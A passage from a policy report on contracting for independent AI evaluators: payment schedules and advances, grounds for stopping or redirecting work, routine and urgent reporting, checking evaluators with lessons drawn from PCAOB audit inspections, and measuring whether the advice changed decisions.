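Other studies found the side effects that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. *Outcome-based contracting for human services* (Tomkinson, 2016) found that outcomes not tied to payment did not improve and sometimes got worse. The review *Drug treatment service procurement* found that under payment by results, more patients stayed off drugs during the programme, but people waited longer for treatment and fewer completed it.

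Payment by outcome can also work well. De Gruyter, Patouna and Carter (2026), in *Alternate Strategies for Incomplete Public Contracting*, compared two contracts for housing support in Kirklees, in northern England. The outcome-based contract cost £3,236 per person, including the cost of managing it, against £4,856 for the contract that paid for services delivered. Under the outcome-based contract, the share of people entering work was 6.2 percentage points higher, and the share who stayed off housing-related benefits was higher by about as much. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the two groups may explain part of these results.

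Kirklees seems to have done better than most. *The performance of performance-based contracting in public outsourcing* (Bel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 740 estimates from 38 studies. De Gruyter and colleagues quote its conclusion that the true effect is "positive but small and not statistically significant", and add that results were weaker in complex services for people.

Outcomes in Kirklees were fairly easy to verify because government records show who has a job and who receives housing benefit. There is no similar record of the AI accidents an evaluator has prevented. Most testing contracts should therefore pay for completed stages, with a fixed fee for exploratory work and no payment for outcomes.

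### A payment schedule and who can afford it

Even neutral milestones can exclude small evaluators if the payments come too late. Suppose a funder agrees a £2 million contract for 24 months of testing, and the work costs the evaluator about £83,000 a month. The funder pays 15% at month 3, when the test plan and secure computers are ready. It pays another 25% after each round of tests, at months 9, 15 and 21. It pays the last 10% at month 27, once someone else has repeated part of the work.

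| Month | Spent so far | Received so far | Gap | Payment now due | Gap with a £250,000 advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £250,000 | £0 | £250,000 | £300,000 | £0 |
| 9 | £750,000 | £300,000 | £450,000 | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| 15 | £1,250,000 | £800,000 | £450,000 | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| 21 | £1,750,000 | £1,300,000 | £450,000 | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| 27 | £2,000,000 | £1,800,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

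Just before the month 9 payment, the evaluator has spent £750,000 and received £300,000, so it needs £450,000 of its own money to cover the difference. It needs the same amount just before the payments in months 15 and 21. If the funder takes a month longer than planned to approve the work, the amount rises to about £533,000.

A large consultancy would hardly notice this. But a non-profit that spends £1.5 million a year and keeps three months' costs in reserve has only £375,000 to draw on, so it could not safely sign the contract. The funder would lose a bidder because of its small reserves, not its skill at testing AI. An evaluator that signed anyway and ran short might turn to developers for quick money, which would undo the checks on its independence.

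The sums are small for a government. If a bank lent the evaluator the money at 8% a year, the interest over the whole contract would come to about £32,000, or 1.6% of the price. But a small non-profit would have difficulty getting the loan, because it has little to offer as security.

An advance would cut the largest gap from £450,000 to £200,000 without changing the total price. The funder pays £250,000 (three months' costs) when both sides sign, and recovers it by halving the month 21 payment. A bigger advance would not reduce the gap further, because the evaluator would still be waiting for the last £200,000 after the work ended. The funder could shorten that wait by paying half of the final 10% when it receives the last report.

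The funder takes on some risk in return. Just after the month 3 payment, it will have paid £300,000 more than the evaluator has spent, and it could lose that money if the evaluator collapsed. To limit this risk, it can require the evaluator to keep the advance in a separate account, spend it only on this contract and return any unspent money if the work stops. Requiring a bank guarantee would defeat the purpose of the advance, because a bank would want the same security as for a loan.

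The advance should also be a lump sum. The French government's partners paid job-counselling firms 30% of the fee for each person they enrolled, apparently because the firms had large start-up costs. That gave the firms a reason to enrol as many people as possible. If evaluators received an advance for every AI model they agreed to test, they would similarly have a reason to take on more models than they could test properly.

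The final payment should depend on whether the evaluator followed its plan and kept records good enough for someone else to repeat the test, not on whether the repeat gives the same result.

### Stopping or redirecting the work

Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. At that rate, one company could release a dozen models during a 24-month contract. It therefore makes little sense for the original contract to name the models to be tested, and some of the tests may become useless before the contract ends.

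The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had this problem with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical proofs that AI-written software and AI-run systems are safe. ARIA (2025) invited bids by 1 October 2025 for an £18 million grant for one organisation to carry out all of the programme's machine-learning research. It had already funded a handful of teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

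ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, programme director David Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon appear without it. He already thought the competition would probably end with no winner, but he had not considered stopping it so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

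ARIA later dropped a second planned competition, for safe uses of AI in physical systems. It let the projects it was already funding in that area run to their scheduled end, and left the contracts for its software tools unchanged.

Stopping before the award cost much less than stopping afterwards would have, because the winner would by then have hired staff. ARIA also kept its promises to the teams already under contract. The loss fell on the bidders, including any that had prepared proposals without ARIA's help. By Dalrymple's account, a few people made the decision in two conversations, which is admirably fast for a public body. A funder of AI evaluators would need a fuller record of such a decision, because a minister or a developer might want a test stopped for a bad reason.

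In its more recent invitation to bid, ARIA warns applicants more clearly that it may make no awards in a round, pause the competition or close it early. The teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build, so it won't take a year to find out that a project is no longer worth pursuing.

A contract for AI testing can list acceptable reasons for changing course:

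- Nearly every new model passes the test, or nearly every one fails, so the results no longer distinguish between them.
- The developer withdraws access, and testing another model would not answer the question.
- Someone develops a clearly better method.
- A more urgent danger appears.

The listed reasons do not include an unwelcome finding. The funder and the evaluator can review these reasons at each milestone and record in a page whether to continue, redirect or stop the work. An official from outside the programme should approve any decision to stop, as with other early terminations.

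The contract also has to set out what the evaluator receives if the funder ends it early. If the funder stops the £2 million contract at month 12, the evaluator will have spent £1 million but, without an advance, received only £800,000. Paying only for completed milestones would leave it £200,000 short through no fault of its own. The funder should pay the evaluator's reasonable costs up to that date and during the agreed notice period. Otherwise the evaluator will have a strong reason to insist that an obsolete test is still useful.

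Contracts that pay for outcomes are even harder to adapt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) temporarily replaced its payment-by-results contracts for employment services with ones that covered providers' costs, according to DWP's *Effective contracting of employment and health services*.

### Fixing the aims and leaving the tasks open

Another way to handle change is to write contracts that allow for it. In *Government AI adoption*, van Lier argues that detailed contracts create "an illusion of accountability" because they are meant to control a future that nobody can predict. He works at Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, which is developing an alternative called formal-relational contracting. The two sides agree on their aims, how they will make decisions and principles for working together, then adjust the tasks as they learn.

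Van Lier is writing about governments that buy AI systems for their own use, and offers an argument without measured results. A close relationship with the funder helps both sides solve problems, but it can make an evaluator reluctant to report something that would embarrass the funder. Vague tasks also make it harder to tell whether the evaluator has done what it was paid for.

A funder can limit these dangers by deciding in advance what may change.

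| Fixed for the whole contract | Open to revision |
|---|---|
| The questions the government needs answered | Which models to test |
| The total price and the rules for payment | How to divide the money between tests |
| Security rules and rights to the data | Which methods to use |
| The evaluator's right to publish | The order and dates of the work |

Revision could then work as follows:

1. Either side proposes a change in writing, with the reason and the effect on cost and dates.
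2. The other replies within ten working days. Until they agree, the existing tasks continue.
3. Someone outside the programme approves any change that moves more than, say, 15% of the budget.
4. The evaluator rewrites the affected milestones before starting the new work, so that nobody sets the conditions for payment after seeing the results.
5. The funder keeps a list of all changes and publishes it with the final report, leaving out sensitive details.

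The funder should describe this process when it first invites bids. A losing bidder could fairly complain if a contract to test hacking skills turned into one on biological weapons, and procurement law often requires a new competition for a change that large.

### Routine reports

Between milestones, the funder needs to know whether the work is on course. A routine report can cover this in a few pages.

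| Item | What the evaluator reports | What the official can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Stages finished, and where the records are | Judge whether the next milestone is realistic |
| Departures from the plan | Each change, with its date and reason | Ask whether the test still answers the question |
| Access refused | The request, the developer's reply, any alternative it offered, and the effect on the assessment | Take it up with the developer |
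| Staff changes | Named people who have left, joined or reduced their hours | Approve a replacement, or pause the work |
| New conflicts of interest | New income, shares, job offers or family ties involving a developer | Ask someone to step aside |
| Incidents | Every incident since the last report, and whether the repair is complete | Warn other evaluators that use similar equipment |
| Spending | Spending against the budget, and cash needed before the next payment | Prevent a shortage from stopping the work |

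The evaluator should write "none" where it has nothing to report. A blank could mean that nothing happened or that nobody checked, whereas a false "none" clearly breaches the contract.

The information on access is more useful when a department employs several evaluators. A developer may have a good explanation for one refusal, but if it refuses four evaluators the same records, the department has strong grounds to ask why.

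Routine reports should leave out provisional findings. Early results often change when the evaluator corrects an error or improves the test, and an official who hears them too soon may act on them or press the evaluator to look again. The findings should go in the final report, which Kalkar and colleagues want to link each conclusion to its evidence, explain conflicting results and identify what the evaluator could not test.

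### Urgent warnings

The exception is a finding that reveals an immediate danger. If an evaluator discovers that a model already on sale gives accurate, usable instructions for making a nerve agent, waiting for the next quarterly report could leave the public exposed for up to three months.

The contract should name a duty officer in the department and a contact at the developer whom the evaluator can reach at any hour, and require the evaluator to send a warning within 24 hours. The warning need only state which version of the model the evaluator tested, what the model did, how sure the evaluator is, who might be at risk and what remains unchecked. The evaluator should send any dangerous details separately, through a secure channel, and only to people who need them.

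It also helps to agree beforehand on examples of what justifies a warning. A released model that gives usable weapons instructions would justify one, as would signs that someone had stolen a model during a test, but a slightly higher score than last year's on a standard hacking test would not. The duty officer will start to ignore warnings if evaluators send them about everything. But an evaluator that could lose its contract over a false alarm may wait too long to send a warning because it wants to be sure. The contract should therefore protect evaluators that give warnings in good faith, and a warning should neither earn a payment nor delay one.

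### How much reporting is too much

Every report takes time away from testing. In 2018, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed the lead researchers on federally funded projects. The researchers estimated that, on average, they spent about 44% of their project time meeting administrative requirements. This figure includes applying for money and getting approvals as well as writing reports, but it still suggests that funders should consider how much time each new requirement will take.

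The cost is much heavier for small projects. If a routine report takes five working days at £600 a day, it costs £3,000. Monthly reports on a six-month, £50,000 project would cost £18,000, or 36% of the award. On the £2 million contract, monthly reports would cost £72,000, or 3.6%, and quarterly ones only 1.2%. A funder could scale its requirements along these lines, although the exact thresholds are a matter of judgement:

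| Size of award | Routine reports | Financial information |
|---|---|---|
| Under £100,000 | One page halfway through | Total spending at the end |
| £100,000 to £1 million | Two pages every six months | Spending by main category, with receipts on request |
| Over £1 million | Up to four pages every three months | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |

Security requirements should depend on how dangerous the work is, not on its price. A £40,000 test of an unreleased model's hacking skills may need constant monitoring, while a £2 million study of published research may need hardly any. Contractors should also promptly report new conflicts of interest, incidents and the loss of key staff, whatever the size of the contract, but a short email is enough.

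The funder can save more time by accepting the evaluator's existing project records and asking for each fact only once. After a year, officials can check which parts of the reports anyone used and stop asking for the rest.

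## Checking the work and acting on failures

An evaluator's routine reports give the funder only the evaluator's own account of its work. A careless team can describe its methods well, so the funder has to check some of the reports against the work itself. Before the work begins, the funder should decide how it will make these checks and what it will do if it finds a serious fault.

### Five ways to check an evaluator

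| Check | What it catches | What the developer has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence file | Unsupported conclusions, skipped tests, undeclared changes of plan | The checker may see confidential records |
| Repeating selected tests | Invented, mistaken or lucky results | Renewed access to the same version of the model |
| Planting known faults | Inattention and weak methods | Nothing for planted records; help with altering a closed model |
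| Giving the same system to two evaluators | Dangers that one of them missed | Access for both |
| Acting on complaints | Pressure, hidden conflicts of interest, faked records | Its staff may speak to the funder |

**Reading the file.** The checker picks a few conclusions from the report and traces each one back to the logs. If the evaluator reported that a model failed a hacking task, the checker confirms which version was tested, counts the attempts and looks for runs that the evaluator left out. This is usually the cheapest check, but it cannot reveal what the evaluator never recorded. The file may also rely on claims by the developer that the evaluator has not verified. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each relying less on the company's own information than the one below it. They place the best current AI audits at the lowest level.

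Anyone repeating an evaluator's tests to check its results needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn. The access agreement should require the developer to keep that version available for a fixed period after the report, perhaps 90 days. The checker also has to allow for chance. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, ten attempts will produce between two and eight successes in about 98% of cases, so one honest evaluator could report a success rate of 20% and another 80%. With 100 attempts, the success rate will fall between 40% and 60% in about 96% of cases. Before starting, the checker should decide how many attempts to make and how large a gap counts as a disagreement.

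Officials can test an evaluator's proficiency by hiding known faults in its ordinary work. For example, an official could add ten altered logs, each showing a model contacting a forbidden address, to thousands of real ones. If the evaluator's reviewers find eight, their detection rate is 80%. If they also find 12 real incidents, the true number is probably nearer 15 (12 divided by 0.8).

That estimate assumes real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones. It is also imprecise, because finding eight of only ten plants is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Someone outside the evaluator must keep a sealed list of the plants and remove them before publication, because an invented incident in a public report would unfairly damage the developer.

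**Using two evaluators.** Governments can estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by having two evaluators test the same system separately. Suppose evaluator A finds ten weaknesses, evaluator B finds eight, and four are on both lists. B found 40% of the weaknesses that A found. If B also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total, and six remain undiscovered. The true total is likely to be higher if A and B use similar methods, because they will then tend to find the same weaknesses. Double evaluation costs about twice as much, so it suits systems for which a wrong answer would do serious harm. The two teams should not discuss their work with each other until both have submitted their findings.

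**Acting on complaints.** An evaluator's junior staff or a developer's engineers may know about misconduct that isn't on record. An official from outside the programme should log each complaint, acknowledge it within a few days and protect the person who made it. A developer could also use complaints to wear down an evaluator whose report it dislikes, so the evaluator should have to respond only to complaints that identify a specific error or breach.

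### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors of US public companies for more than 20 years. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. According to the Cato Institute, the scandals of that time showed that the profession's self-regulation had failed. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards.

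The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how it does this:

1. The PCAOB chose 64 of Deloitte's audits. It picked 48 because of their risks and 12 at random. A team that studies current problems, such as sending audit work to offshore centres, chose the other four.
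2. Inspectors reviewed part of each audit, concentrating on difficult areas. They looked at revenue in 51 of the 64.
3. Inspectors put possible deficiencies to the firm, which could respond. It then received a draft report and had 30 days to challenge it.
4. The PCAOB published its findings without naming Deloitte's clients. By law, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

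Part I.A, the most serious category of deficiency, covers audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits fell into this category. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units.

A company's accounts may be correct even when inspectors find a deficiency in the audit. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are correct, because they see only the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures. NACD, an association of company directors, reports that the PCAOB found deficiencies in 31% of inspected audits (1,451 of 4,668), but that inspections have confirmed 99% of the largest firms' opinions since 2009. An AI evaluator could likewise be right that a model is harmless without having done enough work to know it.

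### What the falling deficiency rate means

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The table shows this share for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) from 2020 to 2025, using figures reported by Thomson Reuters.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four deficiency rate | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

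Other auditors did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's own view, treats the lower rates as real progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions that view. The rate fell from 20% to 8%, whereas the earlier trend would have produced 14% to 17%, and the post puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed some findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The calculation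 also does not rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

Liu and Matsuno's *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (2026) uses a model that shows why the rate is hard to interpret. In simplified form, the model is r = q × π, where r is the reported deficiency rate, π is the true rate and q is the chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency. If q was 80% in 2024, the reported rate of 20% would mean that 25% of the audits were deficient. The 8% reported in 2025 could then mean that q stayed the same and the true rate fell to 10%, or that the true rate stayed at 25% and q fell to 32%. Liu and Matsuno have so far published a research plan but no estimates.

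A funder of AI evaluators can estimate how often its checkers catch faults by giving them some files with known faults. It can also publish how many draft findings its managers removed, and why.

### The PCAOB's standing in 2026

The doubts about the deficiency rate come partly from political pressure on the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, according to CFO Dive, and Canadian Accountant reports a staff reduction of about 5%. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

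Enforcement has weakened too. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 a year earlier, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The PCAOB's chair plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Examining a firm's system can reveal the cause of many separate faults, but inspectors who read few files will find it harder to tell whether the system works in practice.

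One board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that falling deficiency rates should justify a smaller budget if rising rates had justified a larger one. A smaller budget would be reasonable if audits stayed good with less inspection, but research on auditors' behaviour gives reason to doubt that.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* provides the most detailed evidence, using confidential inspection data from 2003 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) summarises the results. After inspectors found a serious deficiency, the audit firm spent 9% more hours on that client's next audit, relative to uninspected audits, and its partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client was less likely to have to correct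 its published accounts. The same office or partner also put more effort into other audits.

When an audit passed inspection, quality fell the following year, and audit hours fell a year after that. About 72% of inspected audits passed, so these declines were common, though auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not relax. The study was not an experiment, and the PCAOB had chosen most of the audits because of their risks, so other differences may explain part of these changes.

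*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of accounting firms' internal checks, found that teams could often predict which audits the firm would inspect and worked harder on those. After a good rating, they went back to their earlier level of effort. A funder should therefore keep secret which reports it will check until the evaluator has finished them, and sometimes check the same evaluator again soon after it passes.

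Publishing the results seems to matter as well. Hanlon and Shroff's *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who thought auditors responded largely to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Inspectors have an interest in believing that inspections work, but a cross-country study described by Amsterdam Business School found that audits improved after countries set up oversight boards, with some evidence that publishing findings and enforcing the rules contributed. In the United States, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

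### How many reports to check

The PCAOB can learn a lot from a sample because there are thousands of audits. Suppose 10% of a large set of reports have serious faults and a checker always recognises them. The chance that n randomly chosen reports are all sound is 0.9ⁿ. The checker has to read 29 reports to have at least a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

A funder of AI evaluators will seldom have that many reports. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If it applied to ten developers, it would produce 20 reports a year. If two of them are faulty, the chance that n checks miss both is (20 − n)(19 − n) ÷ 380.

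| Reports checked out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of the two faulty reports | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 16 | 97% | 63% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The funder needs to check 16 of the 20 reports to have at least a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, because checking 15 gives a chance just below that. Even after checking 16, it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing at least one faulty report. Checkers also overlook faults. If they recognise a fault only 70% of the time, even reading all 20 reports gives a 91% chance of finding at least one faulty report.

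A funder with so few reports should check every one that a high-stakes decision depends on, such as whether to object to a model's release. It can choose some of the others at random, because choosing only by apparent risk would miss faults in places that nobody thought risky. In 2023, three of the 12 serious deficiencies at Deloitte were in audits that the PCAOB had not chosen for their risks, though in 2024 and 2025 all of them were in audits chosen for that reason.

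### What to do about a fault

The response should depend on how serious the fault is and whether the evaluator has made it before.

| Response | When to use it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A wrong figure, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | The evaluator publishes a corrected report and explains the change |
| Repeat work at the evaluator's cost | The wrong model version, missing logs, too few attempts | Different staff, or another evaluator, do the test again |
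| Pause in new work | A security failure, or the same fault again | The evaluator gets no new assignments until it shows that it has fixed the cause |
| Loss of designation | Faked results, a hidden payment, refusal to correct | The evaluator may reapply after a fixed period |
| Recovery of money | Bills for work that nobody did, or payments won with false records | The funder deducts the sum from later payments or claims it back |

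The evaluator should see the evidence against it and have perhaps ten working days to answer. Someone outside the programme should then decide the case. A pause for a security failure can start at once, because waiting could expose other companies to attack. The funder should not punish an evaluator that followed a sound plan, reported its limits and turned out to be wrong, because evaluators would then learn to avoid firm conclusions.

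A correction also has to reach whoever used the report. If a minister allowed a release partly because of a faulty test, the department should tell the minister the same day and consider whether the decision still holds.

The PCAOB's graded response to quality-control problems is a useful example, because the threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix them. PCAOB (2026) announced on 1 September that it had published further parts of two older reports because the problems remained unresolved after a year. A year is too long for AI evaluators, which might use the same faulty method on several new models in that time. A 60-day limit would be more suitable.

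### When few others can do the work

Removing an evaluator is the most severe of these responses, but the threat is weak if the funder can't manage without that evaluator. Suppose an evaluator could save £50,000 by skipping part of a test, with a 45% chance that the funder would notice. Losing its designation would cost the evaluator £1 million, so the expected loss is £450,000 if the funder always carries out the threat. If there is no replacement and the funder would carry out the threat only one time in 20, the expected loss falls to £22,500, which is less than the evaluator would save by cheating. Having to repeat the work at its own expense, costing £150,000, is a milder penalty, but if the funder always imposes it, the expected loss is £67,500, which is more than the evaluator would save.

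Accounting shows how this problem can grow. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents, which reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save the firm. The remaining four now audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that in more than 16 years the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had disciplined some of the biggest firms for only a tiny fraction of the apparent violations its staff had identified. Fear of leaving too few large firms may have been one reason among several.

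The funder has to pay for reserve capacity to make the threat of removal believable. Suppose the main evaluator costs £1 million a year, and a second body keeps a team of four specialists available for £600,000. If back-checks and ordinary evaluations fill 60% of the team's time, the funder gets £360,000 of work that it needed anyway. The remaining £240,000, about a quarter of the main contract, pays for keeping the team ready. Real costs will depend on salaries and on how much other work the team can do.

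The reserve team needs secure computers, any necessary clearances and access agreements with the developers before an emergency. Otherwise the funder will pay for specialists who cannot start work. A cheaper option is an agreement with another government's testing institute, though that institute may be busy testing the same new model.

### The funder's own staff

None of these checks works if the department can't judge what it sees. In 2013 the UK's National Audit Office examined the Ministry of Justice's contracts with G4S and Serco for electronically tagging offenders. The companies had billed the ministry for people they were no longer monitoring, including some who were back in prison. The justice secretary told Parliament that the ministry's contract managers had noticed some of the billing problems in 2008, but nothing substantive had followed. The companies later agreed to settle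 for more than £170 million.

Those officials only had to compare bills with a list of tagged people. Judging whether an AI evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities is much harder. A government that hires more contractors still needs its own experts. The US Government Accountability Office put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990, citing inadequate oversight of contractors, and parts of it were still on the list in 2025. Agencies that sponsor an FFRDC must make sure that the government has the expertise to judge the centre's work, and the same rule would suit any department that hires an AI evaluator.

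Reading the evidence file for one report might take one person a week, or 20 weeks a year for 20 reports. Repeating the main tests for six high-stakes reports, at three weeks each, would add 18 weeks, bringing the total to 38. This is close to a full year's work for one technical specialist, so the department needs at least two to cover absences and resignations. It also needs a contract manager with the authority to act on what the specialists find.

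Thorough checking is expensive even for a large regulator. The PCAOB expected to inspect 930 audits in 2024, when its budget was a little under $400 million. That is roughly $400,000 per audit, although the budget also paid for setting standards and enforcing them.

The funder's checkers can have conflicts of interest too, since the people best able to judge an evaluator may have worked for it. The PCAOB's new chair is a retired Ernst & Young auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Nothing suggests that he influenced his former firm's results, but CLS Blue Sky Blog proposes that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff took no part in their old firms' inspection reports. A funder can avoid such doubts by publishing who checked each report and who stepped aside.

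### Whether checking makes evaluators too cautious

Evaluators who expect someone to examine every decision may choose tests that are easy to defend over tests that might reveal something new. They may also spend their time on paperwork, or report "insufficient evidence" when they could have reached a conclusion.

Auditors describe something similar. In *PCAOB Inspections*, which drew on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) found that auditors regarded the inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury. The auditors thought inspections had improved their work, but they also thought firms documented too much and tried to manage the inspectors' impressions. Auditors have a reason to complain about inspections, but their criticism is more believable because they also acknowledged the benefits. Clients may also pay for the extra work. *The Unintended Consequences of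 the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that, outside the Big Four, clients of firms inspected annually may get better audits than clients of firms inspected every three years, but may also pay significantly higher fees.

The objection is a good reason to change what checkers look for but not to stop checking, since auditors' effort fell after they passed an inspection. Checkers should ask whether the evaluator recorded what it did and whether its conclusions follow, not whether they would have chosen the same test. Exploratory work needs complete logs but not a detailed plan. An evaluator that promptly reports its own mistake should have to correct it but face no further penalty, unless the mistake was reckless or endangered others.

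The funder should also check whether an evaluator is too cautious. It can ask a second evaluator to assess a few of the systems for which the first reported insufficient evidence. If the second reaches a well-supported conclusion with the same access and time, the first probably gave up too early.

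## Measuring whether the advice made a difference

A report can pass every check and still have no effect if the minister ignores it or had already decided to do what it recommends. A funder that wants to know what its spending achieved has to ask four separate questions.

| Question | A possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice correct? | Compare it with repeat tests, later events or later expert opinion | Sound advice can turn out badly by chance, and a warning can prevent the event it predicted |
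| Did anyone use it? | The share of recommendations the department adopted | Officials may have planned the same steps already |
| Did it change a decision? | Compare the decision with what the department had said it would do | Something else may have changed officials' minds |
| Did the change reduce harm? | Count incidents, or time how long a safeguard resists attack, before and after | Serious incidents are rare, and better monitoring finds more of them |

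Advice can be correct and change a decision without improving the outcome. For example, a department might cancel an AI system after an adviser correctly warns that it leaks personal data, but nobody is safer if staff then switch to a public chatbot that leaks just as much. A persuasive adviser who is wrong can also do more damage than one who is ignored, so influence alone doesn't show that the advice helped.

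### Adoption and contribution

Adopted recommendations are easy to count, so their number tends to appear in annual reports. If an adviser makes 20 recommendations and the department adopts 15, the adoption rate is 75%. But if the department was already planning 12 of those 15, the advice accounts for at most 3 adoptions out of 20 recommendations, or 15%. The department may have adopted even those three for another reason, such as a newspaper story or pressure from an ally.

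This calculation assumes that the department would have carried out all 12 of its plans. Departments often drop plans, and an adviser's support may save one. Advice can also improve the details of a plan or bring it forward by a year. The funder should record such effects separately, with evidence for each, because otherwise an adviser could claim some credit for almost everything the department did.

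Memory is a poor guide to what officials intended. Someone who followed good advice may honestly believe they would have done the same anyway. The department should therefore record its intentions before the adviser reports:

1. It lists the decisions it expects to make and what it would do about each one today, with a date and a rough probability.
2. An official outside the programme keeps a dated copy that nobody can edit.
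3. When the advice arrives, the department marks each recommendation as planned, contrary to its plans, or new.
4. It records each decision and the reasons, and checks a year later whether it carried the decision out.

An invented record for one department might look like this:

| Decision | Intention in January | Advice in March | Decision in April | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what AI agents do | Yes, from July | Yes | Yes, from July | Nothing |
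| Give all staff a new AI model | Yes, in May | Test it for data leaks first | Test first | The launch waits for the test |
| Pay for a second evaluation | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Publish the test results | 40% likely | Yes | Yes | Possibly the advice |

An adoption rate would credit the adviser with three successes out of four, but the record shows one clear change and one possible change. The record is also a fairer test of an adviser who mainly stopped plans from going ahead, because a cancelled plan leaves little trace unless somebody wrote it down.

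Officials can spoil the record by writing vague intentions, or by talking to the adviser beforehand and recording what they expect to hear. An adviser judged on this measure alone would have a reason to make surprising recommendations. The department should use the record to learn whether the advice was worth having, and should not base the adviser's fees on it.

### Advice that is credible, relevant and fair

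A widely used account of why governments act on some advice and ignore the rest comes from environmental research. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that advice must seem credible, relevant and legitimate to the people it is meant for. Credible advice is technically sound and comes from a source they trust. Relevant advice bears on a choice they face and arrives in time. Legitimate advice comes from an unbiased process that considered the views of those affected. The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the same claim more briefly.

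Cash and colleagues think advice usually fails if it falls too low on any one of these qualities. They give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored because it did not address the questions they had to decide. Raising one quality can also lower another. If an evaluator lets a minister help choose the questions, its report will be more relevant, but the minister's opponents may trust it less.

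The evidence is mainly case studies of subjects such as water management, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. The 2003 article drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Case studies can show in detail how advice went wrong. But the theory is hard to disprove, because a researcher who already knows that officials ignored a report can nearly always find some quality it lacked, and Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is enough.

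In *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016) studied 15 cases of environmental planning, using surveys of decision-makers and expert reviews of each case. Legitimacy predicted whether the research affected policy, but credibility did not. According to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, contact with landowners, businesses and conservation groups made policymakers more likely to see the research as unbiased.

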